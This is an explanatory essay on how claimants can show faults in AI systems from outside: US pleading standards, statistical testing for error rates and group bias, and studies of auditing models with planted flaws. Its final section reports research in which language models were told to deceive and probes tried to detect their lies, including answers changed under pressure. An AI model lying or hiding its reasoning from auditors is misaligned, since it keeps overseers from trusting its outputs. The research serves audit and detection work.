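# What outsiders can prove about an AI system's faults before seeing inside it

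## What a claimant must show before the evidence is opened

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen job applicants, handle insurance claims and predict which offenders will reoffend. A fault in such a system is a property that makes it produce wrong, unfair or dangerous outputs. The people harmed by a fault usually see only its result, such as a rejection, a refused payment or a score. The company that builds or runs the system (the provider) holds the model and the records of its use. A person who sues (the claimant, or plaintiff in United States courts) therefore has to describe the fault from outside, often before any court has ordered the provider to open its files.

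In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing court had a risk score for Loomis from COMPAS, a proprietary program. He could read his scores and check the inputs, which came from his criminal history and his answers to a questionnaire, but he could not see how the program calculated the scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that due process did not require any further disclosure, in part because earlier validation studies had found the program reasonably accurate. It did order that future reports with a COMPAS score carry written warnings, including one that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

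Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a record like Loomis's leaves a great deal open. A high score might reflect something about Loomis himself, the average for a group the program assigned him to, or a mismatch between the people its developers calibrated it on and the people Wisconsin sentences. One person's inputs and outputs are consistent with all three. Loomis was a criminal defendant contesting his sentence. Someone who sues over a refused job or a denied insurance claim starts with the same kind of record but has to do more with it, because it must be enough to get the lawsuit past its first stage.

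### The stages of a federal lawsuit

A civil case in a United States federal court begins when the claimant files a complaint, pays a fee and delivers a copy to the defendant, according to the U.S. Courts guide *Civil Cases*. The complaint says what happened and what the claimant wants. The defendant can answer it or file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case. The grounds for dismissal listed in the guide include improper delivery of the papers and a claim that the law does not recognise. The second ground, which lawyers know as Rule 12(b)(6), is the one that matters for AI claims. The provider does not have to produce any documents for the judge to decide a motion on this ground. The judge takes the complaint's factual statements as true and asks whether they would entitle the claimant to anything.

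Discovery usually comes next. Each side must hand over relevant evidence, including internal documents and data. Judges can arguably allow some discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending, but few do. Surviving the motion does not settle what the provider must disclose. Federal discovery covers what is relevant and proportionate to the case, and Cen and colleagues describe providers disputing both relevance and proportionality, saying that the claimant has not shown a need for the material, or that it is a trade secret or too costly to produce.

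After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. Allegations are no longer enough by then. As the Department of Justice's *Civil Procedures* explains, a case goes to trial, before a judge or a jury, only if it survives these earlier stages and the parties do not settle.

A complaint must state facts, but it does not need to prove them. The Supreme Court made this distinction clear in January 2026 in *Berk v. Choy*, a medical malpractice case. Delaware law required malpractice claimants to file an affidavit from a medical professional supporting the suit. The justices held 9–0 that this requirement does not apply in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy*, because Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure calls for a "short and plain statement of the claim".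 The Court wrote that Rule 8 "sets a ceiling" on what claimants must provide about the merits, as quoted in the law firm Wilson Elser's summary, *Supreme Court Blocks State Affidavit of Merit Laws in Federal Court*. By the same logic, a claimant need not attach an expert's test of an AI system to a federal complaint. It is harder to determine how much factual detail the complaint must contain.

### From *Conley* to *Iqbal*

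For fifty years, a claimant had to show very little before the evidence was opened. In *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), Black railway workers alleged that their employer had wrongfully fired them and that their union had not protected them as it protected white members. The Supreme Court accepted these general allegations and said a judge should dismiss a complaint only if it was beyond doubt that the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would justify relief. The complaint only had to give notice of the claim, and the details could come later in discovery.

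Dodson (2026) illustrates this regime with two fired employees in *Twiqbal*, an essay whose title combines the names of the two cases that ended it. One complains of being fired over a heart tattoo and loses at once, because federal employment discrimination law does not protect tattoos. The other says only "I was fired because of my race" and would generally have survived a motion to dismiss, however unlikely the story. A bare statement that an AI system had rejected someone because of race would presumably have survived too.

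The change came with the Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. William Twombly* (2007). The defendants were regional telephone companies that had inherited local monopolies from the break-up of AT&T. A 1996 statute required them to share their networks with new competitors. Customers sued, alleging that the companies had all obstructed the newcomers in similar ways and stayed out of one another's territories. The customers inferred an agreement from this parallel conduct. Their case depended on that inference, because the conduct violated antitrust law only if the companies had agreed to it.

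The Supreme Court threw out the complaint by seven votes to two. It reasoned that parallel conduct was consistent with a conspiracy, but just as consistent with each company acting in its own interest. The "obvious alternative explanation" was that firms that had grown up as monopolists were "sitting tight" and expected their neighbours to do the same. A complaint must contain enough fact to make the claim plausible, not merely conceivable. The Court said this did not require probability, only "enough fact to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of the agreement. It also retired *Conley*'s "no set of facts" sentence.

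Some lower courts took *Twombly* to be a rule for expensive antitrust cases. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim, was one of thousands of men detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he spent months in the most restrictive unit of a Brooklyn detention centre. He alleged that the Attorney General, John Ashcroft, and the director of the FBI, Robert Mueller, had subjected him to harsh conditions because of his race, religion or national origin. The law he relied on required him to show that they intended to discriminate, not merely that they knew their subordinates were doing so.

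The majority went through the complaint in two steps.

1. It set aside allegations that merely stated a legal conclusion. Iqbal's statements that Ashcroft was the "principal architect" of a discriminatory policy, and that both men "knew of, condoned" and agreed to it, dropped out here.
2. It took the remaining facts as true and asked whether they made the claim plausible, a judgment for which judges may draw on "judicial experience and common sense".

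Two substantive factual allegations remained, that the FBI had arrested thousands of Arab Muslim men and that Ashcroft and Mueller had approved restrictive detention until the FBI cleared them. The five justices in the majority again saw an obvious alternative explanation. They reasoned that Arab Muslims had carried out the attacks, so a lawful search for their associates would disproportionately affect Arab Muslims even if no one intended it to. Justice Souter, who had written the *Twombly* opinion, dissented. He saw no principled way to tell which of Iqbal's allegations were conclusory.

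Scholars disagree about how demanding this plausibility standard is. According to *Pleading Standards* (2009), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Iqbal* introduced a probability requirement while disclaiming one, because it lets a judge dismiss a complaint whenever lawful conduct looks likelier than unlawful conduct. Reinert, in *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025), argues that the Supreme Court itself has since applied something closer to *Conley*. His main example is a 2024 decision in a suit by the National Rifle Association, in which the justices rejected an appeals court's alternative explanation and told judges to read a complaint as a whole, with reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Reinert argued *Iqbal* for the losing side, but the 2024 opinion does say what he reports. In a 2025 ruling that points the other way, the Court rejected one of Mexico's allegations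 against the gun maker Smith & Wesson as "all speculation". Lower courts decide nearly all motions to dismiss, and studies disagree about how much their dismissal rates changed.

The main obstacle for a person with one rejection from an AI system is that the rejection has other possible explanations. A biased model could have caused it, but so could a weak application, a change in the cut-off score or a human manager who overruled the software. Cen and colleagues list this kind of argument among those that recur in disputes over AI evidence. They call it model multiplicity, meaning that many explanations could account for the same outputs, and only some of them would make anybody liable.

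How much the obstacle matters depends on the legal claim. Iqbal had to plead discriminatory purpose, so an innocent reason for the lopsided arrests defeated his claim. A disparate impact claim alleges that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately without justification. It does not require intent. The lopsided result is part of the wrong, and a lack of intent is no defense. The claimant still has to connect the result to a particular policy or system, and a single rejection does not do that either.

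### What outsiders can reach

Between one rejection letter and the provider's complete files lie several levels of access.

| Level | What the outsider has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Own outputs | The decisions or scores one person received | A record of that person's treatment |
| Black-box access | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Changing one input at a time; calculating rates over many outputs |
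| Output probabilities | The numbers the system assigns to its possible answers | Seeing small shifts that leave the final answer unchanged |
| Activations | The intermediate values inside the model as it handles an input | Looking for internal signals that accompany an output |
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model computes | Running and altering a private copy |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | Tracing an error or gap to its source |
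| Logs | Records of the system in actual use | Finding out how it treated other people, and which version ran |
| Documents | Design decisions, internal tests, correspondence | Learning what the provider knew and chose |

Loomis had only the first level of access. He could not submit different questionnaire answers to see whether his score changed, so he lacked even black-box access.

The rows are not strictly ranked. Someone with the weights could test a model for months and never learn that its developers had known of a fault, which one internal memo might reveal. Cen and colleagues argue that different kinds of access can often substitute for one another. A provider unwilling to release source code might offer supervised testing and its internal test results, and the claimant might learn as much from those. They add that access of any kind is of little use without expertise and computing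 power, which providers also have more of. Such substitutions help once the parties are bargaining over discovery, but a claimant whose complaint is still being challenged has nothing to bargain with yet.

Who the outsider is matters as much as the level. The injured person knows things no tester does, such as what the application contained and what harm the refusal caused. That person can also sue. Federal courts require standing, which U.S. Courts describe as a connection to, and harm from, the matter in dispute. An independent tester, such as a university group or a newspaper, may send a system thousands of inputs and measure its errors precisely, but usually lacks an injury of its own to sue over. A statute may let a public authority demand logs and documents without first filing a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss. But the authority chooses its own cases, and an injured person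 can seldom compel it to investigate. Much of the practical difficulty is getting evidence from the tester or the authority to the person who can sue.

### The two errors of a threshold

Any rule about how much a claimant must show before discovery can lead a court to wrongly dismiss a claim that the hidden evidence would have proved, or to let an unfounded claim proceed and put the defendant through needless discovery. The plausibility standard is one such rule, and the European Union's new product liability rules contain another.

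The *Twombly* majority worried mainly about unfounded claims. It cited a report that discovery accounts for as much as 90 percent of litigation costs when parties use it actively, and it feared that defendants would settle "even anemic cases" to avoid the expense. It doubted that judges could keep discovery within bounds. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought they could do so by controlling discovery strictly and examining the evidence at summary judgment. He objected that the majority had ended the case before the companies had even denied making an agreement.

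Some good cases are wrongly dismissed because the claimant cannot plead enough facts without discovery, and cannot get discovery without pleading those facts. Dodson takes this description from the law professor Jonah Gelbach, who calls the problem a catch-22. Cen and colleagues use the same term for a later stage of AI cases, when a claimant must justify a request for access with information that only access would provide.

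When complaints look alike, making the threshold stricter or looser cannot separate the good claims from the bad. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 rejected applicants sue, each able to allege only a rejection and membership of a protected group, and that the providers' files would prove 30 of the claims. A judge who dismisses them all wrongly dismisses 30, and a judge who admits them all sends 70 unfounded claims into discovery. Now suppose an outside test supports 24 of the 30 good claims and, mistakenly, 7 of the 70 bad ones. A judge who admits only the claims the test supports wrongly dismisses 6 and wrongly admits 7, making 13 errors in total instead of 30 or 70.

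Unfounded claims that get through are also easier to count than well-founded claims that are dismissed. An unfounded claim leaves legal bills and, if it lasts long enough, a judgment for the defendant. When a judge dismisses a well-founded claim, the provider's files stay closed, and usually nobody finds out what was in them.

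## Measuring error rates and group differences from outputs

One rejected application doesn't prove that a system is faulty, because the rejection could have many explanations. A tester with black-box access can submit hundreds of applications with known contents and use the answers to calculate statistics such as an error rate or a gap between groups. The arithmetic is the same as in an opinion poll. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a fault and which inputs to submit.

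### Estimating a rate

A tester who wants to know how often a system goes wrong works through five steps.

1. Define the fault, precisely enough that two people reading the same output would agree on whether it counts. The definition affects the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, then also any failure to refuse, then also gibberish. The model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, which counts against it only under the widest definition. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers.
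2. Choose the inputs. Ideally they are a random sample of what the system receives in real use.
3. Submit each input more than once. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get different answers.
4. Score every output as showing the fault or not. People can do this for a few hundred outputs. For many thousands the tester usually needs an automatic grader, often another language model.
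5. Calculate the rate, and an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

If *x* of *n* outputs show the fault, the estimated rate is *p* = *x*/*n*. The standard error (SE) measures how much that estimate would vary from one sample to the next:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The 95% confidence interval runs from *p* − 1.96 × SE to *p* + 1.96 × SE. If the tester repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 264 successes in 300 trials, where the rate is 0.88 and the interval runs from 0.843 to 0.917. It also warns that this simple formula behaves erratically when the rate is close to 0 or 1, especially in small samples. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are safer in those cases. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least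 95% coverage, but its interval is wider.

Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the width of an interval takes four times as many queries.

### The gap between two groups

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outputs, *p*₁ − *p*₂. When the two groups are separate samples, its standard error combines the uncertainty in both rates:

SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

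Suppose a tester submits 400 matched applications for each of two groups, and the system passes 200 from the first group (50%) and 160 from the second (40%). The gap is 0.10. The standard error is √(0.25/400 + 0.24/400) = 0.035, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. Because the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the size of the gap is still quite uncertain.

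Four hundred applications per group is about right for a gap this large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / gap² applications in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the groups' pass rates. That comes to 384 here. A gap of two percentage points around the same pass rates would require nearly 10,000 per group.

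United States employment practice uses a ratio instead. Under the four-fifths rule, in guidelines published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In the example the ratio is 0.40/0.50, exactly 0.80, so the second group is not below the threshold, but one more rejection in that group would put it there. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.69 to 0.93, so a sample of this size cannot settle whether the system's true ratio is below 0.80. The guidelines make some allowance for this. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

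The gap and the ratio can also lead to different conclusions, depending on how many applicants pass overall. The table assumes 400 applications per group.

| Pass rates | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 15% and 5% | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | 0.80 |

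The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the statute in place, so people could still bring disparate impact claims, but it is unclear how much weight courts would still give the guidelines.

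### Faults that rarely appear

If a tester finds no faults, the estimated rate *p* is 0 and the simple formula gives a standard error of zero. That would mean the fault certainly never occurs, which no sample can show. The tester can instead calculate how high the true rate could be even though the sample contains no faults. If the rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent queries all show no fault is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3/*n*, the "rule of three" in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). After 3,000 queries without a fault, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

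*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that a system for turning plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering notation succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper concludes only that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for the mix of cases and models it tested.

By the same reasoning, a tester needs log(0.05)/log(1 − *r*) queries for a 95% chance of seeing a fault with rate *r* at least once. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 queries, that is about 30,000 queries. A test of 3,000 queries has a 26% chance of finding this fault, but a system that answers a million queries a day would produce it about 100 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) identifies the much larger number of queries after release as a reason why testing before release misses failures, even when the test inputs resemble real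 ones. It proposes forecasting these failures from far fewer queries by measuring each query's risk on a continuous scale and extrapolating.

A claimant has a somewhat easier task than a provider. One confirmed failure is enough to show that a fault exists, whereas a provider needs a great many clean results to show that it is absent or very rare. But one failure is weak evidence of how often the fault occurs. A single failure in 3,000 queries is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

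These methods apply to faults the tester has defined in advance. A clean result on one fault is no evidence about another that nobody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) partly addresses this gap with an upper limit on the chance that the next input will trigger a kind of failure not yet seen. The limit is updated as testing goes on. In its simplest form, the method needs inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The limit then holds for that distribution, and an outsider may not know whether it matches real use.

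### Changing one attribute at a time

Even a precisely measured gap between groups may reflect differences in what the groups submitted. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, cite graduate admissions at Berkeley. The overall figures suggested bias against women, but women had applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates. They argue that the legal question is usually whether the outcome would have been different if the person had belonged to another group.

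Paired testing puts that question to the system directly. The tester submits the same application twice and changes only one attribute, usually a name that signals race or gender. Pairs in which both versions get the same decision contribute nothing to the gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the first group's version passes, and *c* the number in which only the second group's does, then for *n* pairs

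gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

The 400 matched applications in the earlier example were pairs of this kind, so this formula suits them better. Suppose that only the first version passed in 60 pairs and only the second in 20. The gap is still 0.10, but the standard error falls from 0.035 to 0.022 and the interval narrows to 0.06 to 0.14. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such data, compares (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) with 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level. Here the statistic is 19. For small samples, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval over a narrower, nominally 95% interval that contained the true value only 80% of the time in the worst case.

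Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether fourteen language models treated Black and White job applicants differently. They took 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had identical histories, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-named applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (interval 1.82 to 2.43). Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

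An even larger experiment randomised names rather than pairing them. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real-world data. They gave each résumé a random name that signalled race and gender and asked GPT-3.5 to score it from 0 to 100. Since the qualifications were random, they should average out across the groups, and a difference in mean scores should come from the name.

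Black women scored 0.379 points higher than otherwise similar white men, white women scored 0.223 points higher, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower. These differences look small on a 100-point scale, so An and colleagues calculated their effect if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of the sample. Compared with similar white men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be accepted, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

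A disadvantage of 1.4 points is far too small to trigger the four-fifths rule, because the ratio would be about 0.96. An 80% chance of detecting it would also require roughly 18,000 résumés per group. The measured difference also depends on which groups are compared. When An and colleagues compared all Black candidates with all white candidates, the difference was only 0.074 points and not significant at the 5% level, because the higher scores of Black women largely offset the lower scores of Black men.

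The 2025 version of the study, published in *PNAS Nexus*, covers five models. All five scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than white men, according to the authors' summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025).

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, whereas An and colleagues found that it favoured women. The two teams used different résumés and prompts, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a yes or no. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites another conflicting pair of résumé studies, which tested the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found neither. A measured gap seems to depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model. Results for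 a language model may therefore not apply to a screening product built on it, so someone rejected by an employer's product should test that product if possible.

The format of the test can also outweigh the effect being measured. *Fragile preferences* had models choose between two candidates shown together. In comparisons between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini picked the woman 54.8% of the time, but it picked whichever candidate was in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. A tester who always put the man first would mostly be measuring position. Showing each pair in both orders or scoring each application separately removes the problem.

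Comparing scores for the same résumé under two names cannot show whether a system penalises one group or rewards the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a third version of each résumé with no name. Some models scored the named résumés lower than the nameless one, and others scored them higher.

The main weakness of paired tests is that they measure only the effect of the attribute the tester changes. A system that marks applicants down for their postcode will treat two names at the same address alike, but may still reject far more members of one group. Disparate impact law and the four-fifths rule are about outcomes for real applicants. A tester can also vary postcodes, schools or career breaks, but has to guess which ones matter and know how common they are in each group to work out the overall effect.

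### What spoils the numbers

A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling, but not for a badly chosen set of inputs. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 8% of questions in Spanish and 1% of questions in English. A tester who asks equal numbers of each will report an error rate of 4.5%. If only a tenth of real questions are in Spanish, the rate in use is 1.7%. A tester who knows the real mix can easily correct for this by reweighting, but the record of what people ask is in the provider's logs. Prompts designed to provoke a failure are an even worse basis for estimating a rate, although they can show that the failure is possible. An and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the problem. Their résumés were simpler and more alike than real ones, and their results may not extend beyond entry-level jobs.

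Repeated answers to one prompt tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. The stress test with three definitions of failure collected 9,000 answers per model from only 90 prompts, about 100 answers to each. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rate is about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if the answers were independent. If ρ were 0.1, the 9,000 answers would be worth about 830 independent ones. The software package described in *evalci* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single answers. Gao and colleagues did the same with their job postings, and their main conclusions held. A tester with a fixed budget should generally use more inputs rather than more repeats, unless the aim is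 to learn how the system treats one particular input.

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that this randomness hardly matters for a legal claim, because individual answers vary while patterns across a population stay "stable and testable". They are probably right about a fixed model given enough queries, but their example is weaker than it looks. They describe the résumé experiment as 500 iterations of evaluating 361,000 résumés, but in the 2024 preprint the 500 repetitions are new analyses of random 20% subsamples of existing scores. These repetitions show that the result does not depend on a handful of résumés, but not that GPT-3.5 would give the same scores if asked again.

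A provider can also replace the model behind a product without telling its users, and the new one may behave quite differently. In Gao and colleagues' test, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and then to no significant gap in GPT-5.4-mini. A tester who sent queries both before and after the first of these changes would report an average that described neither model. The usual precautions are to finish the test quickly, record the date and any version number with every answer, and send the same small set of control queries throughout. A sudden change in the answers to the control queries suggests that something has changed on the provider's side, but it doesn't show which version handled a claimant's application months earlier.

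Automatic graders make errors of two kinds, missing real faults and flagging outputs that are fine. When a fault is rare, the second kind can dominate. Suppose 1% of outputs are faulty, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the good ones. It will flag 2.9% of all outputs, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flags will be false. If human reviewers check a random sample of the grader's decisions, the tester can estimate both error rates and correct for them:

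true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The correction adds uncertainty because the tester estimates the grader's error rates from a sample. Recent models still make many labelling errors. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), 87% to 89% of the labels that GPT-5.6 Sol assigned at the first of three levels were correct, as were 73% to 76% at the third. These figures are for grammar labels, so they give only a rough idea of how accurately a model would label faults.

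Grading errors that are equally common in both groups make a real gap between them look smaller, while unequal error rates can make a gap appear where none exists. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers to people who write standard English and 6% of good answers to people who write in a dialect, the second group will appear to get worse answers even if the system treats both alike. The human check therefore has to cover each group separately.

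The last problem is that a tester can make many comparisons and report the most striking. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) used 30 paired prompts to generate letters for men and women, then compared the letters on 32 measures of language. If there were no real differences and the measures were independent, 32 tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one "significant" result 81% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. When Gao and colleagues applied it to their fourteen models, two of the nine racial gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant, those of Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast.

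The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report, and a provider can't check that number from the report alone. Testers can protect themselves by writing down the comparison before they collect any data. If they find a striking difference they hadn't planned to test, they can test it again on new queries, which may take only a few hours with black-box access.

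## Which faults queries can find and which need a look inside

A tester who measures the gap between two groups has already decided what to look for, but many claimants only suspect that a system goes wrong for people like them. They don't know which input is responsible or how many others it affects. Researchers have planted faults in models and had a person or a program look for them, to study how well an outsider can find an unknown fault and how much it helps to see inside the model.

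### Planted flaws in medical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on patient records from the International Stroke Trial. The models were of four kinds, from a logistic regression to a neural network, and each used 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang then made three copies of each model, planted one flaw in each copy, and mixed the 24 flawed copies with the 8 clean originals.

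The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could only run calculations and get the audited model's predictions for any patients it invented. Its prompt asked it to describe the model and list problems of three kinds, but didn't mention that anyone had planted a flaw. Astra audited every model three times, typically in about 16 minutes. Liu and Yang set the judging rules beforehand, and a program applied them.

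They measured the flaws in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a predicted risk *p*. A shift of −1.0 lowers a predicted risk from 50% to 27%.

| Planted flaw | Effect on the predictions | Runs in which Astra found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for patients with two or three particular features | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Made a known danger sign, such as drowsiness, lower the predicted risk | 21 of 24 |
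| Implausible step | Raised or lowered the log-odds by 1.0 above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before entering the trial | 24 of 24 |

Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversal. The three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as only 24 independent trials, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

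Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary search script, which found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the script, because they wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to supply the medical knowledge and devise its own search. Even so, someone who can name the kind of fault and query the system freely may not need an advanced AI auditor. Neither result shows what happens when the kind of fault isn't known in advance, because Astra's prompt also named the three kinds.

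Astra also listed many problems besides the planted flaws. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed the check, though Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the model's predictions by at least 0.25 log-odds on average. For 412 of the failures, the model did contain what Astra had described, in the right direction and at least half the stated size, but below that threshold. Nearly all of these were steps in tree-based models, which sort patients at cut-off points, so their predictions always move in small jumps. The median jump was 0.15 log-odds, which would move a risk of 50% to about 54%. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of patients, though not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, described something the program could not find in the model.

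Liu and Yang sorted the failures this way only after seeing the results, and they set no minimum size, so some of the "real" steps are trivial. The lists were no better on the clean models, where Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs, and in 11 of those runs the program could not find the first problem listed. A list like this is poor evidence by itself. But an outsider can check each item with further queries and discard the ones that fail, without any data from the provider.

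Seeing the weights as well would probably have made little difference. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) compared access to the weights with access to only the predictions, using networks trained on simulated patients. With a calculator, Astra recovered every planted relationship in networks of up to 38,401 weights under either kind of access. With the weights in its prompt but no calculator, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights.

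One of these networks was faulty because Liu and Yang had trained it on data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra found the affected group in all six runs with a calculator, including three that used queries alone. The queries showed that the network gave these women strangely low risks. Neither the queries nor the weights could show why, because the cause was in how somebody had recorded the deaths.

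These results came under good conditions for an outsider. The audited models had a short, fixed list of inputs and returned an exact risk for as many invented patients as Astra chose to submit. A hiring product that answers only yes or no reveals much less with each query, and a limit on applications reduces the number of queries. A chatbot accepts any text, so no search can cover more than a tiny part of what people might type.

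### When access is worth more than queries

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much different resources help an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (as a measure of computing power) and how much of the audited model the probe could access. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the model's raw score or word probabilities, and further levels added the activations of its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

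For the first task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers and had the probes estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 4 to 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an outsider can calculate with enough queries. A provider can still argue that the tester chose unrepresentative inputs, but it has little basis for saying that only someone with the weights could measure the gap.

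The second task gave the opposite result. The probe received a query and an answer, and had to detect whether the developer had substituted the model's answer to a different query. Goyal and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen substituted answer than to a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

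Probes that saw only the final prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had, because a bare "yes" contains no information about the input that produced it. Also showing them the raw score raised the average by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input by another 0.05. The average was then about 0.69, so even probes that saw every layer often failed.

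The third task was to detect lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had labeled simple statements true or false after being told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction. Its scores depended on both its access and the number of transcripts it was trained on.

| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
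|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer. Access to each further layer added 0.01 or less. These are averages, though, and results differed widely between models. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model for which more transcripts could replace access to its layers.

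Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on three kinds of lie that were not in their training. The model denied knowing something to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, chose a different answer under such pressure, or claimed the opposite of its established self-description. With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Scores were close to chance when the model chose a different answer under pressure, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. More transcripts generally made scores on the new kinds of lie slightly worse.

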